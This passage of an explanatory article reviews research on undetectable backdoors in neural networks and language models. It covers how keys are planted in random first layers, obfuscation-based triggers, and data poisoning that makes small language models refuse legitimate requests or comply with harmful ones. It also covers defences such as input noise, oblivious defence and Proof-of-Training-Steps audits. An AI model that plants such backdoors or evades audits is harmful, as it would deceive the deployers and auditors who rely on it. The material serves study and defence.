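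Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, and a random key changed 48.9%. With stricter settings, the real key changed at least 99.8% of them. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

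That experiment shows that the attack is easy to program, but it adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Collins and colleagues don't report trying the tests on a backdoor that the tests should catch. Their inputs also had at most 128 numbers, and they acknowledge that the theory gives no guarantee at that size, because it describes what happens as models grow.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power could not reveal

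The 2022 proofs leave open the possibility that a tester with enough time could find the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that possibility for a class of deep networks. A network belongs to this class if it meets three constraints:

- Its first layer is a matrix of *m* × *n* random numbers from a normal distribution, which training leaves unchanged. It turns an input of *n* numbers into *m* numbers, with *m* much smaller than *n*.
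- The remaining layers preserve distances to within a known factor. A small change in what enters them can't cause a huge change in the output, or a large one a tiny change.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For these networks, the total variation distance (TV) between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(*m*/*n*), apart from a constant and logarithmic factors. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, even a tester that sees all the weights is right with probability at most (1 + TV)/2. For inputs of *n* = 1,000,000 numbers and a first layer that reduces them to *m* = 1,000, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.032. Ignoring the other factors, no tester would be right more than about 51.6% of the time.

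To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list *z* of *n* numbers, each 1 or −1, then draws the rows of the first layer at random from those whose product with *z* is extremely small. Adding *z* to any input therefore hardly changes the first layer's output.

This selection might leave a statistical trace that could reveal the backdoor. Let *N*(*A*) be the number of lists *z* that work as a key for a matrix *A*. The attacker's method produces each matrix with a probability proportional to its honest probability times *N*(*A*), so it slightly favours matrices with many keys. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that *N*(*A*) is close to its average for most random matrices, so the selection barely changes the distribution. A simple test that adds up the squares of the numbers in the first layer has an advantage of roughly √(*m*/*n*), so the bound can't be improved much.

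This backdoor does roughly the opposite of the loan backdoor. The owner can change an input and be sure that the output will stay almost the same, but can't choose the output. That could harm a system meant to detect differences between inputs. Whether an equally well-hidden backdoor could give the owner more control is an open question.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the owner's power by dividing the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest difference that the owner gets with the key. They call this ratio the backdoor's strength and prove that it is at least about

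2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β),

where β is the factor by which the later layers can distort distances. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner an ability that nobody else has. This part of the theorem does rely on the assumed difficulty of lattice problems, whereas the limit on detection needs no unproved assumption.

The 2022 random-feature backdoor has a strength below 1. An outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer) that are stronger than those the key provides. The outsider's method must work about as well on honest models, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. So the bank still couldn't tell whether its model had the backdoor, but a dishonest customer would have little reason to pay for the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes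 than natural adversarial examples do, but they didn't analyse what an outsider could achieve.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on small pictures of clothing. They used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's output for the altered picture was closer to its output for the original than its output for another boot was. The network had *m* = 256 and *n* = 784, so √(*m*/*n*) was 0.57, far too large for the theorem to guarantee that the backdoor is hidden. In a separate test on a 10 × 100 matrix, the key gave a result of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. They acknowledge that with such an extreme setting the backdoored matrix is no longer statistically close to an honest one, though finding the difference might still take an impractical amount of computing.

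A developer could also use the same trick honestly, to prove that it trained a model. It could plant *z* in the model and later reveal *z* as proof, since nobody else could have found such a list.

### How far the proofs reach

Ordinary language models don't meet the conditions of these white-box proofs. For example, training changes their first layer instead of leaving it random. Researchers have tried several ways to extend the theory to more realistic models, but these weaken the guarantee somewhat.

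*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers obfuscate every model before publishing it, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs always give the same outputs, no efficient tester can tell their scrambled versions apart.

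Suppose a developer adds to an honest model a lock that opens only if a generator turns part of the input into a certain stored number. The generator expands a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all 2λ-bit numbers. If the stored number is truly random, almost certainly no input opens the lock. The model then behaves exactly as before, and after scrambling nobody can tell that the lock is there. Now suppose the attacker replaces the random number with one the generator produced from a secret seed. The seed opens the lock, but no efficient tester can distinguish the new number from the random one. Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable as well.

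For language models, the researchers also assume that there is a way to hide the seed and signature in natural-looking text. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical because this kind of obfuscation is so inefficient. The proof also requires honest developers to publish scrambled models. If they don't, a deployer can refuse a scrambled model as suspicious.

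In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and others build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a language model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that no efficient attacker or auditor can elicit this backdoor's behavior, even with full access to the weights. The backdoor would defeat a trigger scanner such as Microsoft's. But it isn't fully undetectable, because someone inspecting the weights might still find that something is there.

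Two teams extended the work to widely used image classifiers in May 2026. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the final layers of a trained classifier and cover it with random noise. On a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked 93.5–99.6% of the time in three types of network. Three known detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a deployer who knew the original classifier's accuracy might notice the larger drops.

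The team proved that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that the backdoored classifier should be compared with the original, since honest developers don't normally add this noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector mustn't reject the noisy clean version, because it gives the same answers as the original. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to prove that a model contains a backdoor. But a deployer that only wants to avoid backdoors can reject any model with unexplained noise, and the proof doesn't rule out detecting that noise.

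Eggen and colleagues insert a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the classifier already uses to separate two classes. Their backdoors survived five defences, except when the defence also made the model useless. They conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable but have not proved it.

| Work | Models | What the researchers established | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Proof for black-box access | One-way functions |
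| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer | Proof for white-box access | Hard lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Proof for white-box access | Obfuscation of all honest models; for language models, also a way to hide data in text |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under three constraints | Proof for white-box access and unlimited computing | A fixed random first layer |
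| Choudhary and colleagues | Common image classifiers | Proof in comparison with noisy clean models | Sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | Common image classifiers | Tests and a conjecture | No proof |

These proofs therefore don't show that looking for a backdoor in an ordinary downloaded language model is hopeless, but nobody has proved that scanners can find every backdoor in such a model either.

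### Adding noise to inputs

A bank that can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. The doctored loan application needs exactly the right digits, so small random changes would usually spoil the signature.

The bank has to choose how much noise to add. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the averaged answers for the original and doctored applications will be nearly the same, but more noise also makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes or an error-correcting code, which keeps a signature readable after some of its digits have changed.

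*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for a malicious trainer to get around this defence, which is to make the model give the wrong answer for one chosen applicant and for every similar application. All the noisy copies then lead to the same wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

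In that 2024 paper, the researchers propose never running the model on the suspicious input or anything close to it. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their simplest example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and computes

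*P*(*P*(*x* + *u*) + *P*(*y* − *u*)).

Suppose the task is 7 + 5 modulo 100 and *u* is 38. The program first computes 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = −33, which is 67 modulo 100. It then computes 45 + 67 = 112, which is 12 modulo 100. The user gets the right answer without asking for 7 + 5, so it doesn't matter whether that sum was among the wrong ones. If errors occur independently, all three steps are right 61% of the time. The user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

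The same idea works for a model if the correct answers have a simple structure. For example, if credit scores were a linear function of the applicants' details, the correct score for an applicant exactly halfway between two others would be the average of their scores. The bank could run the model on many random applicants related in this way and combine the results. The attacker can't corrupt the answers for most ordinary applicants without reducing the accuracy that the bank has already tested.

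Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The bank gets a whole clean model in the yes-or-no case. For linear functions and polynomials, it gets a clean answer to one question at a time, which takes less computing. Neither method needs access to the weights, and both guarantee that the result will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

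The assumption is about the task, so an attacker can't make it false by changing the model. But nobody knows such a formula for the correct answer when a model is asked to write a program or summarise a report. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defence is possible. In their version of the problem, the trigger is an input chosen at random, and the attacker must then alter the model so that it gives the wrong answer on that input. The defender sees the altered model but has no correctly labelled examples from the original.

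"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" shows that with unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, a defender can protect every class it could efficiently learn and some that it could not. Defence is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which probably include large neural networks, because a neural network can carry out any computation that a circuit of logic gates can.

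This doesn't contradict the 2022 proofs, in which the attacker designs the trigger and the model together. An attacker who can't choose the trigger may have to make a change that is easier to find or undo.

### Checking the training instead

The white-box proofs compare two ways of producing a model, so a verifier might do better to check how the model was produced. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifiable delegation, in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. Making the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also specify every detail of the training in advance, which a bank that hires a company for its expertise can't do.

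Proof-of-learning, from 2021, replaces the mathematical proof with a record of the training. The trainer keeps the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An auditor loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next and compares the weights. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses. Repeating long stretches of training takes too much computation for large language models. The audit also happens after the trainer has finished, and it can miss small changes to the weights, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

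Small changes are a problem because rounding errors build up over thousands of steps, so even honest repetitions don't match perfectly. The auditor has to accept some difference, and an attacker can try to stay within it. By 2023 some researchers, including several who had worked on the original method, had published a critique, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

Seddik and colleagues' alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks single steps while training is still going on. In one step, the trainer feeds the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. The procedure is as follows:

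1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights.
2. The trainer carries out a step and reports the new weights, the batch of examples and all the settings.
3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, or the last few, and keeps the earlier layers fixed.
4. The auditor calculates the distance ‖*W*ₐ − *W*ₜ‖ between its own new weights for those layers, *W*ₐ, and the trainer's, *W*ₜ. It rejects the step if the distance exceeds a threshold, which it sets by repeating honest steps and measuring how much they vary.

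Keeping the earlier layers fixed doesn't affect the check of a single step, because the update to the last layer depends on the weights at the start of the step. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's don't, so their results increasingly differ even if the trainer is honest. In the team's tests on a small Llama model, detection got worse when the auditor checked more than one step at a time.

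The tests used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed to have used clean examples but had poisoned part of the batch so that the model would refuse legitimate requests or comply with harmful ones. For most models, the distance rose clearly when 10% of the batch was poisoned. The Llama model's last layer showed a clear change only at 50%, but checking a few more layers improved detection. When the trainer hid three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times as large as for a single poisoned step.

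Poisoning at these levels can do damage. With 10% of each batch poisoned, the Llama model refused 56.4% of legitimate requests that contained the trigger and 7.7% of those that didn't. At 25%, the figures were 88.1% and 32.0%. A tester would probably notice a model that refused so many legitimate requests without the trigger.

Seddik and colleagues report how much the distances changed, but not how often the auditor would catch an attack or wrongly accuse an honest trainer. Each batch held 16,384 tokens, or about 128 examples of the maximum length, so poisoning 10% of a batch means poisoning about 13 examples. A single poisoned example would change the update much less, and the team did not test rates that low.

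Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time needed to run it. At that rate, checking every step of a $10 million training run would cost about $3 million. The auditor can save money by checking a random sample of steps. If it checks 5% of them and 60 steps are poisoned, it has a 95% chance of examining at least one poisoned step. But if the attacker needs to poison only one step, the chance is 5%.

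The method also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and it doesn't work well with LoRA fine-tuning, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged. It checks only whether the trainer did what they reported. If the trainer poisons a batch and includes it in the report, the auditor will get the same weights and accept the step, so someone also has to examine the data.

### Why the record must cover the random numbers

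In the random-feature backdoor, the attacker uses the correct data and training program but the wrong random numbers. An auditor who repeats the training with the numbers from the trainer's record will get exactly the same backdoored model and approve it. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe has the same property, because the dishonest procedure differs from the honest one only in how it generates the first layer.

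Proof-of-Training-Steps records the starting weights and random seeds because the auditor needs them to reproduce a step. This record doesn't show that the trainer chose the starting weights honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to deal with this: the verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together so that the result is random if at least one server is honest.

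In practice, a short seed might be enough. The verifier would choose the seed, and a standard public program would expand it into all the random numbers for the training. Even if the trainer chose the seed, it would have trouble planting this kind of backdoor. In Collins and colleagues' first model, which had 1,200 rows, about one honest row in five happened to fit a given key. The chance that all of them would fit is about 1 in 10⁸⁴⁴, so the trainer could not realistically find a suitable seed by trying different ones.

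Nobody has shown that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model just by choosing its random starting weights. Training then changes those weights many times, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive it. But recording an agreed seed takes almost no work compared with repeating the training, so an auditor has little reason to skip it.

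Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint usually can't run any of these audits, because they require the training data and the intermediate weights. The developer, or an auditor with access to the training, has to run them and publish a signed statement of the result. That statement helps only a deployer who trusts the signer.
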